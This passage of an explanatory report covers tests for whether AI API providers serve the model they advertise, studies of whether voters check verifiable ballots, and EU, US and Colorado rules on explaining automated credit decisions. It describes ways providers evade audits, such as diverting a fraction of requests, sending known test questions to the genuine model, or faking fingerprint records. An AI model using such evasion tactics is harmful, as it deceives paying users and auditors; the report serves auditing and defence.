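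In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. An endpoint is one company's version of one model, and each of these served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Many companies run these models at 16-bit precision, so the researchers flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the outputs of its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated model, did. Endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together, which didn't see the results before publication.

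A service can fail the test without using another model. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the original model's, and a change in the sampling settings could also make answers less varied.

### Diverting some of the requests

A provider can make cheating harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by mixing answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from a compressed copy of it. When the compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test flagged the service only about 5% of the time, about as often as it flags an honest one.

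The drop is sharp because the MMD is a squared distance. If the service sends a fraction *ε* of requests to another model, the MMD shrinks to *ε*² of its value under full substitution. At 20%, the MMD is only 4% of that value, so the user needs roughly 25 times as many samples to detect the substitution.

Cai and colleagues tried several other methods on compressed models:

- Classifiers trained to tell the original's text from the compressed copy's were right about half the time, no better than guessing.
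- Asking the model for its name didn't help, because both versions give the same one. A hidden instruction can also make a model give a false name.
- Benchmark scores barely changed for the two largest models. On three of four benchmarks the difference was less than one percentage point, so this kind of substitution may do users little harm on such tasks.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The strongest evidence came from log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the service's model. A user who has the model's weights can compare these values with those from her own copy, but many services return only a few of them or none.

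More recent tests are better at detecting partial diversion. In *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the user runs the claimed model on their own hardware to measure how improbable each of the service's answers is under that model. Changes in the service's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the test first adjusts one temperature value until the batch as a whole looks typical. It then counts the answers whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above the expected level, and flags the service if there are too many. In one setting, the limit was seven in 200.

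With 200 requests, this method had at least a 69% chance of detecting that 10% were diverted to a substitute model in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10% diversion on short answers. However, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer and giving long answers, the new method's chance of detection never exceeded 7%, even with 25% of requests diverted.

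### Honest services that look different

Two companies running the same weights can give measurably different answers because each chooses its own settings, software and hidden instructions. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of endpoints that offered the same model, according to Parikh's *Forty Questions* (2026).

Hidden instructions are the biggest problem for these tests. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a system prompt to genuine models and found that Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time. The rank-based uniformity test did so 53% of the time. For each prompt, that test takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, and it checks whether the service's answers rank evenly among the local ones (*DiFR*, 2025).

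Wang and colleagues tested the model's choice of tools instead of its wording. They offered it several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and recorded which one it used. Added instructions rarely changed the choice, so the false alarm rate fell to 7%, and the test still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. The test takes about 1,000 requests.

Whether this kind of alarm is false depends on what the provider promised. A hidden prompt doesn't matter to a user who only wants the advertised weights. But the more sensitive test is more useful if the provider promised her the model without additions, or if she worries that the prompt promotes the provider's products.

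### Audits of live services in 2026

Users can test resellers of closed models against the developer's official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined unofficial resellers, which often charge less or sell in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven failed a check that compares an endpoint's replies to crafted questions with the replies of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the check wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

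All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official service. Yet the fingerprint check identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues say that performance alone isn't enough to determine why the scores were lower.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises by asking about obscure facts at the edge of that model's knowledge. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, right or wrong, while other models give different answers. Seven of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms disagreed with the official model too often to pass, and six of the seven were sold as Claude models. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.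 Once the questions were ready, testing the most expensive model cost about 67 cents.

Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies. He asked each one 96 questions such as "Name a color", four times over, and compared the one-word answers with profiles of 94 models. The audit cost $7.20, and 92 endpoints matched the model they claimed to offer. The other four show how many explanations a mismatch can have:

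| Advertised model | Closest match | Further evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Usually named itself Gemma, and billed Gemma's token counts | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Other K2.5 endpoints gave similar answers with reasoning turned off | Probably a setting |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | The endpoint belonged to the model's own developer | Unresolved |
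| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B, then Grok 4.5 in later runs | Reasoned at much greater length than another provider's version | Unresolved |

The token counts settled the first case. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same message has a different billed length on each. For three test messages, the supposed Maverick endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as Gemma. Other companies' Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21. On the day of the audit, four out of ten ordinary requests for Maverick on OpenRouter came back with Gemma's token counts.

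These failure rates can't be extrapolated to AI services in general. The three audits used different tests, and none sampled the market at random. Unofficial resellers also have more opportunity to cheat unnoticed than companies on a marketplace that names its suppliers. A provider that knew Parikh's published questions could send them to the genuine model. He suggests keeping some questions secret, but he hasn't tested this defence.

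### Fingerprints of the computation

A test can be much more precise if the provider records something about the computation itself, though it then needs the provider's cooperation. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use the activations in the model's last layer, which are the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. The method works as follows:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations and packs them into a 258-byte record.
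2. The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through her own copy of the model. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the reply, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
3. She compares her largest activations with the recorded ones. A computer stores such numbers in a form like scientific notation, with one part for the size and another for the digits. The check fails if the sizes disagree for more than 90 of the 128 numbers, or if the digits differ too much where the sizes agree.

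Requiring exact equality would be too strict because ordinary floating-point runs differ slightly between machines. The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least.

In tests with up to 2,000 prompts, the method caught every change of model and every hidden instruction, including one to praise tacos, with no false alarms across different chips and software. It also caught 16-bit runs presented as 32-bit ones, but had difficulty reliably telling 8-bit runs from 16-bit ones. No errors in 2,000 independent trials is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%, and no theorem covers a provider that tries to cheat in a new way. For example, Ong and colleagues note that a provider could write the reply with a cheap model, then run the finished text once through the advertised model to produce a valid record.

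The records for a 200-token reply take up about 2 kB, thousands of times less than a FlashProve proof. However, checking them requires the model's weights and hardware that can run the model. Users of closed models don't have the weights, and few users of large open models have the hardware.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no special hardware. The user hides three extra tokens at random places in her prompt and compares the model's raw scores for them with a published list of correct values. Honest runs differed by at most about 11 in total, while even one step of extra training changed the scores by at least 471. But the provider must process the prompt in encrypted form so that it can't see which tokens are the test, and this is much slower than ordinary processing. The weights must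 also be public, and users have to trust whoever compiled the list.

### What a difference can establish

If a service fails one of the output tests, its answers probably differ from the reference, but the user needs other evidence, such as Parikh's token counts, to find out why. A pass covers only the prompts she used and the days she used them. She may also be paying for tokens that never appear in the answers. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that providers of reasoning models often bill for more than ten times as many hidden tokens as visible ones, and customers can't verify them.

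People who buy access to a closed model directly from its developer have no independent copy to compare it with. They can save today's answers and compare them with next month's to test whether the service has changed, but they can't test whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

The tests also can't determine which model produced a particular answer. If a provider sends a tenth of its requests to a different model, a user may be able to prove this but still not know whether her own question was diverted. Even an answer to which the claimed model assigns a very low probability doesn't prove that another model wrote it, since honest services produce a few such answers too.

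A refused loan applicant is in a worse position because she has one decision, no reference copy of the bank's model, and no practical way to submit hundreds of applications.

For hosted language models, though, these tests have two advantages over a cryptographic proof. They examine the service that customers use, with its usual arithmetic and hidden instructions, whereas most proofs cover a special version that uses integer arithmetic. They also work on providers that would refuse to supply a proof. When Parikh reported the Maverick endpoint, the company replied that it was serving Meta's official release and didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day, and by 20 October, six days after the report, it no longer listed the endpoint.

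## Studies of whether people check

The mislabelled Maverick endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter after one person tested it and reported the result. Checks on loan decisions or chatbot answers would also need someone to run them, and a failed check would need to have consequences. User studies of such checks appear to be rare, so most of the evidence is by analogy, from encrypted messaging and from elections in which voters can check their own ballots.

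Unlike a voter, who knows whom she voted for, a refused applicant doesn't know what the right decision was. But her phone can do the comparison for her, whereas voters in some of the studies had to spot an error by reading a printout. The studies are therefore better evidence about whether people start a check and act on a failure than about whether they would spot one.

### How voters check a ballot

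*Recommendations to OSCE/ODIHR (on How to Give Better Recommendations for Internet Voting)* (Willemson, 2026) discusses three things a voter may want to confirm: that the system recorded her choice ("cast as intended"), that this vote reached the ballot box unaltered ("recorded as cast"), and that the final count included it ("counted as recorded").

Estonia has let people vote over the internet since 2005. In 2011 a student wrote demonstration malware that could rig votes on a voter's computer, and from 2013 voters could check their votes with a phone. Heiberg and Willemson, in *Verifiable Internet Voting in Estonia*, describe the scheme, which covers the first two properties:

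1. The voter's computer encrypts her choice using fresh random numbers, signs the result with her electronic identity and sends it to the server.
2. The computer displays a QR code containing the random numbers and a reference to her vote.
3. She scans the code with her phone. The phone downloads the encrypted vote from the server and uses the random numbers to find out which candidate it contains.
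4. She checks that this is the candidate she chose.

Malware that changed a vote on the voter's computer would also have to get past the check on her phone. The phone can't check the count, which depends on everyone's votes. In 2017, Estonia added a way to verify the count.

ElectionGuard, a free set of tools that several US towns and counties have tried, works with paper ballots. According to the Center for Civic Design (2024), which studied its use in College Park, Maryland, the scanner encrypts each ballot and gives the voter a confirmation code. She can look up the code later to check that her ballot is in the final count. She can't tell from the code alone whether the scanner encrypted the choices she marked.

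A voter can also end up checking the wrong record. Willemson discusses an attack in which an altered voting program submits the real vote, then crashes before showing the QR code. The voter assumes her vote didn't go through and tries again. This time the program submits a vote for another candidate but shows her the QR code for the first vote, so her phone displays the right candidate. The check doesn't reveal whether a vote is her latest, because someone who had forced her to vote a certain way could then find out whether she had changed her vote. A bank could exploit a similar gap by proving an early decision and later replacing it with one that has no proof.

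### How many voters check

| Estonian election | Internet voters who tried to check their vote |
|---|---|
| Local, 2013 | 4,542 of 133,808 (3.4%) |
| European Parliament, 2014 | 4,250 of 103,151 (4.1%) |
| European Parliament, 2024 | Nearly 10% |

The first two rows come from server logs that Heiberg, Parsovs and Willemson analysed in *Log Analysis of Estonian Internet Voting 2013–2014*. The last comes from *I-voting* (2025) by RIA, Estonia's Information System Authority, which called the rate the highest to date. RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025) reports that more than 270,800 people voted online in the October 2025 local elections. If one in ten had checked, about 27,000 people would have done so.

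Logs like these are much better evidence than what people say they will do. *Innovation and Elections* (Center for Civic Design, 2025) reports that almost all of the 109 voters interviewed after an ElectionGuard trial in Idaho in 2022 said they would check their code.

### The experiment with altered printouts

Some US polling places use ballot-marking devices. The voter makes her choices on a touchscreen, the machine prints a paper ballot, and she takes it to a scanner. A hacked machine could show her the right choices on the screen and print different ones. A recount wouldn't reveal this, because the paper ballots would be wrong, so the voter has to notice the error on her printed ballot.

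Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested whether voters check their printed ballots. They set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, using real voting machines modified to change one contest on every printout. The 241 participants thought they were trying out a new type of machine, and voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 ballot. An observer recorded whether each person looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

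| Help that voters received | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing, a statement that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
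| A list of candidates to vote for, and the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The groups that got help were small, and only the combination in the last row produced a statistically significant increase in reports. The sign had no measurable effect, and 11 of the 30 people in the group that had it never noticed it.

The result for voters without help fits what researchers saw in a real polling place. In *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, Appel reports that half of the voters there didn't inspect their ballots, and that the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests.

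Looking at the printout wasn't enough to identify the error in Ann Arbor either. About 36 of the 91 people without help looked at their printouts, but only seven of the 91 correctly described the error in the exit survey. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) reports a much better result from a similar experiment with 108 people, in which 76% of those who examined their printouts noticed a change. But the participants' task was easier. They all had a list of candidates to vote for, some received repeated reminders, and some of the printouts had 40% of the contests changed. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), people who were required to compare their printouts with such a list made only four errors in 1,440 contests.

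People can evidently find errors if they have something to compare against and a reason to look. Software that verifies a proof always has something to compare against, so it should catch most of the errors that people miss when they look. People would still have to run the software and report what it found.

### When a few checkers are enough

Suppose each of a bank's customers checks their decision with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the bank wrongs *n* of them. The chance that at least one wronged customer notices is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the same formula as for an auditor's random sample.

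| Customers wronged | 2.5% check | 5% check | 10% check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 92% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

If a bank secretly used a harsher model on a hundred people, and they checked at Estonian rates, at least one of them would very probably notice. The first column also applies to a bank where 5% of customers check but only half of those who find a failure report it.

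These figures assume that the people the bank wrongs are as likely to check as anyone else, but some groups check less than others. In Estonia's 2014 election, women cast just over half of the internet votes but were only 26% of the people who checked. About 2% of the women who voted online checked, compared with 6% of the men. An attacker who altered ten votes would have a 48% chance of being noticed if all ten belonged to men, and 19% if all ten belonged to women. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that malware on a voting machine could similarly target voters who skip contests or who use large text or an audio ballot.

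A bank could learn even more if customers had to request their proofs, because it would see who asked. The Estonian scheme avoids part of this problem because the computer has to send the vote before the voter decides whether to check it with her phone, so malware can't alter the vote depending on her decision. A bank could do the equivalent by publishing a commitment to each decision before anyone asks for a proof. Sending the proof with the letter would be even better. The customer's phone could then verify it against a public log without contacting the bank, so the bank would never find out who had checked.

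The formula gives no reassurance to a customer whom the bank singles out, because her chance of finding out depends on whether she runs the check herself, not on how many other customers check their own decisions.

### Comparing codes in messaging apps

In messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, the company's server sends each phone its contacts' encryption keys. A dishonest company, or someone who hacked its server, could substitute their own key and read the messages. To rule this out, two people can compare a code computed from their keys by reading it out over the phone or scanning each other's screens. Researchers call this an authentication ceremony.

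In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) had 36 pairs of people try to find and complete the authentication ceremony in three apps. BYU News' *How secure are your messages?* summarised the problem: people didn't know about important security options or didn't use them. A follow-up paper, *Action needed helping users find and complete the authentication ceremony in Signal*, noted that people in laboratory studies couldn't complete the ceremony unless someone told them about it and its importance in advance. Even then, finding and completing it took about 11 minutes. Vaziripour and colleagues responded by building a version of Signal with prompts and a simpler ceremony.

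Few people would spend 11 minutes on every new contact, let alone on every chatbot answer. Besides ease of use, studies need to test whether people notice a failed check, and a trial in which every check passes can't show that. Haring, Tiefenau and colleagues (2024) pointed out that an earlier study had found one type of ceremony, which relies on social media accounts, very easy to use, but hadn't included any attacks on it.

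### Software that checks by default

WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage have since added automatic checks. The app compares a contact's key with an append-only log, so two people no longer have to find the right screen and compare numbers. When Apple introduced its version, however, users had to turn it on.

With AI services that use secure hardware, the phone runs the check and doesn't send a request if the check fails. The user doesn't have to notice a problem or complain, so the share of people who check is effectively 100%.

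A phone can check a loan decision only after the harm has happened, so the software can only warn the applicant. The form of the warning matters. Bernhard and colleagues cite research on fraudulent websites in which people were far more likely to heed a warning that interrupted them than one they could ignore. In their own study, a poll worker's question at the scanner also seemed to help more than a sign.

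Automatic checks also produce more false alarms. Messaging keys change whenever somebody reinstalls the app, so an alert often has a harmless cause. If one honest decision in a thousand failed the check because of a damaged download or outdated software, a bank with a million customers would produce a thousand false alarms, and ten genuine alarms would be hard to find among them.

### Checking on other people's behalf

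People who don't want to check can hand the job to someone they trust. For the ElectionGuard election trial in Idaho, the research organisation MITRE wrote its own program to verify the published election record, according to ElectionGuard's *Preston Idaho 2022*. Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues (2024) say in *ElectionGuard* that observers, candidates, the media and voters can all verify an election run with these tools. One competent verifier is enough to find an error in the published count, even if few voters check it.

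Checking that the record contains a particular person's ballot requires something from that person, such as details from a receipt. In France's 2022 legislative elections, citizens abroad could vote online, and the organisers brought in an independent third party for the first time (Cortier, Gaudry and colleagues, *French 2022 legislatives elections*, 2023). The third party, a group of researchers, ran a website for by-elections in 2023 where voters could enter details from their receipts. The foreign ministry had appointed the researchers, so voters who distrusted the ministry had some reason to distrust the website too.

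A consumer group or trade union, which members choose for themselves, could do the same for their loan or benefit decisions. It could write and maintain the verification software, which few individuals could do, and confirm that all its members had received the same commitment. Members could run the software on their own phones and report only failures to the group, which would keep their finances private. If the group checked every member's decision and its members made up 5% of the bank's customers, the figures in the 5% column would apply.

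They would apply only if the bank didn't know who belonged to the group, because a bank that knew could treat members correctly and wrong everyone else. Members who rely on the group's findings are also trusting an auditor again, although they can repeat its check on their own cases whenever they doubt it.

### Proving a failed check to others

A voter who finds an error on her printout can get a new ballot, but she can't prove that the machine was at fault, because nobody else saw what she pressed. In the exit survey in Ann Arbor, 44 participants mentioned a discrepancy, and five of them thought they might have caused it themselves.

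Officials therefore have to judge complaints by their number, and Bernhard and colleagues calculated how few there might be. If a candidate leads by 1% and each polling place has 1,000 voters, an attacker can reverse the result if about five altered ballots per polling place go uncorrected. If voters corrected 20% of altered ballots, officials would receive an average of 1.25 complaints per polling place. At the 6.6% rate in the experiment, they would receive about one complaint for every three polling places.

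Rerunning an election is so costly that officials would want many complaints first. If they required complaints from 1% of voters and the margin was 0.5%, voters would have to catch more than 80% of the altered ballots. If complaints from 0.1% of voters triggered an investigation, voters would have to catch about 29%.

Experts disagree about what low rates of checking mean for ballot-marking devices. In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) stress that hand-marked ballots avoid the risk of hacking at the marking stage. In *On the security of ballot marking devices*, Wallach (2019) argues that election officials can gain confidence in the machines with reasonable auditing procedures. Kortum and colleagues cite his work for the view that one voter noticing an error can be enough for the authorities to isolate and examine a machine.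 Low rates of checking would then be far less worrying, but only if officials took seriously a single complaint that the voter could not prove.

Willemson similarly argues that if the program that crashes affects many voters, at least one of them will very likely report it. But he acknowledges that Estonian law does not require officials to annul the votes after any particular number of reports. The law lets the National Electoral Committee annul them for a "material violation of law", and he thinks lawyers will want to keep that discretion.

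Signed records make the number of complaints less important. In the French by-elections, each voter's receipt carried a reference to her ballot and the server's digital signature on that reference. Cortier, Gaudry and Glondu explain in *Rapport de vérifiabilité individuelle* that voters could check the signature on the researchers' website until the count and look up the reference for ten days afterwards. If a validly signed reference had been missing from the final list, the voter could have shown her receipt to anyone, and the signature would have been evidence against the server. Checking the signature early matters because a receipt with an invalid signature proves nothing.

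Outsiders also need to scrutinise the details of such a scheme. Debant and Hirschi, in *Reversing, Breaking, and Fixing the French Legislative Election E-Voting Protocol*, found attacks on the French system, and the organisers adopted their fixes for later elections.

A bank could sign a file containing the application, the decision, the commitment and the proof. If the proof was invalid, the applicant could give the file to a journalist or a court, and anyone could confirm this by running the verification program. If two customers had signed files with different commitments for the same date, the files would show that the bank had used two models.

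A missing proof is harder to document because an applicant can't show that she never received it. She could ask for it through a third party that records the request and the reply, such as the consumer group.

Election designers have to be careful with records that let voters check their votes, because a voter who can prove how she voted can sell her vote or come under pressure to show it. Estonia let voters check for only 30 minutes after voting in 2013, and for 60 minutes in 2014. Loan applicants don't face that problem, so a bank can give them lasting evidence, although showing it to someone may reveal their finances.

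### User studies of certificates for AI decisions

Research on certificates for AI decisions is still mostly technical. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an AI agent's actions come with proofs that they comply with a formal policy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which is closer to the refused applicant's situation, proposes using secure hardware to let grant applicants and appeal boards verify how an AI system assessed a proposal. It notes that applicants and appeal boards need different things from verification than a safety regulator does. Neither paper provides evidence about what applicants would do with the result.

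Studies of voting suggest that many people affected by automated decisions would not understand how to verify them. *Intelligo Ut Confido*, a paper on how voters understand verifiable voting, describes earlier research in which people drew diagrams of how three voting systems worked. They focused on casting the vote, and the verification features remained unclear to them. In research on another system, Selene, people seemed to understand verification better after seeing someone manipulate a vote. Selene's users also reported more confidence in the system, but people can feel confident without being able to recognise a failed check.

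Researchers could test directly whether people check by giving them realistic loan decisions, some with valid proofs, some with invalid ones and some with none, and recording who ran the check, who noticed a problem and who complained. They should also ask those with valid proofs what they think the proof means. An applicant who takes "the bank used its committed model" to mean "the bank treated me fairly" may not complain when she should.

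## What the law lets an affected person demand

In the EU and the United States, applicants refused by a bank can usually demand some explanation, and in some cases a review by a human. The law doesn't entitle them to a cryptographic proof that the explanation is true or that the bank used the model it announced.

### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 restricts a company's solely automated decisions if they have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises them, or if she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, she can ask for a human to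 intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a bank can claim that a loan officer made the final choice. A proof would show that the refusal matches the model's output, but not whether an officer gave the case any thought. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

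Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision and about its likely consequences for her. The regulation doesn't define "meaningful", and a dispute over a cheap phone contract brought the question of what it requires to the CJEU.

### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. She had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to Recent Developments in European Consumer Law's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and a court agreed that it had told her too little. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the court's decision, found that the agency had already done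 enough. CK challenged this, and a second Austrian court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step in the computation isn't enough, because the person couldn't follow either one. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) summarizes the duty as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

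The agency can't refuse to explain merely by invoking a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the proceedings as closed. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever that access would endanger a trade secret.

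In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK had reason to doubt what the agency told her, and the list of subjects at the head of the judgment includes verifying the accuracy of the information provided. But where a company invokes a trade secret, the authority or the court sees the evidence, and the customer may have to take the word of that authority or court for what it contains.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

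The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies even if a human made the final choice, so a bank can't avoid it by having an officer sign a loan refusal. It covers only certain uses that the Act classes as high-risk, and only decisions that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

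The starting date of Article 86 has become uncertain. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The package postponed the obligations for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026), but it didn't change the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026).

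Article 86 has probably applied since August, because it is in a different chapter from the obligations for high-risk systems. But a court may have to decide, because a bank could argue that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that no credit model has that status until the postponed rules apply.

The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). An applicant may therefore already have a right to ask about the AI's role, even though the Act does not yet require the bank to tell her that it used AI.

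### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant, usually within 30 days. The notice must either give the reasons or explain how to get them. As the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* explains, the reasons must be specific, and a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

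A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit report. The lender must tell the applicant which agency supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If her file contains a stranger's default, the right to dispute it is more useful to her than a proof.

In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, applied the duty to give specific reasons to lenders that use AI. They may not pick reasons from the regulator's sample checklist if those reasons don't specifically and accurately describe why the model refused the applicant. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports another circular from May 2026, but its description closely matches one from May 2022, so the date may be a mistake. Whatever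 the date, the duty comes from Regulation B.

According to the CFPB's archived post *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, a lender giving its reasons need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of employment" without saying how long would have sufficed.

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing the main reasons. For scoring systems, the official interpretation of Regulation B lets them pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people who narrowly passed or the average of all applicants. Suppose a bank again gives 0.6 points per unit of income and 0.8 per unit of savings, and requires 1.5 points. An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 0.9 gets 1.32 points and is refused.

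| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Savings | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she falls short mostly on income (by 0.18 points, against 0.04 for savings). Compared with all applicants, she falls short mostly on savings (by 0.24 points, against 0.06 for income). The bank could prove it followed either method correctly, but the main reason it gave her would depend on which method it chose.

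### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments and relies on notices and individual rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, employment, housing and insurance.

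Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe, in plain language, the decision and the role an automated system played in it. The person can then:

- ask for the system's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used;
- have inaccurate data corrected, though not opinions, predictions or scores;
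- ask for a human with the authority to change the decision to review it, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act lets a company withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the person that it is withholding something. Unlike the CJEU's ruling, the act doesn't require the company to show the withheld material to an authority or court.

Colorado changed its position on whether companies must also give reasons while it was drafting the detailed rules. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required companies to disclose the principal reasons, any inferences behind them and the person's score. One example was a tenant who had to pay a larger deposit because a system scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The October draft removed the separate duty to state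 principal reasons, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

The department adopted its final rules on 19 November. *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises the requirements for notices, data correction, human review and record-keeping, but doesn't mention a duty to give reasons. Federal law already entitles refused borrowers to reasons, so the change matters more to people such as tenants.

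Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so applicants can't sue under it as they can under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the GDPR. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI has also put enforcement on hold. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that an April court order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request to block the law. That request is due 28 days after the rules are adopted, or about 17 December, and xAI may decide not to file it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Someone who gets an inadequate notice in early January may therefore have no one who can enforce her rights under the act.

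### Whether a proof would meet these duties

A bank that sent only a proof would breach all of these laws. If the CJEU considers a formula too hard to follow, then so is a proof, which is a file of numbers that only software can read. A proof could still back up some of what the bank has to tell the affected person.

| Law | What a proof could add | What the bank would still owe |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Evidence that the explanation fits the committed model | The explanation, in understandable terms |
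| AI Act, Article 86 | Evidence that the decision matches the model's output | An account of the model's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | Evidence that the bank picked its reasons by a declared method | The specific reasons |
| Colorado's act | A commitment that fixes which version the bank used | A plain description, data correction and human review |

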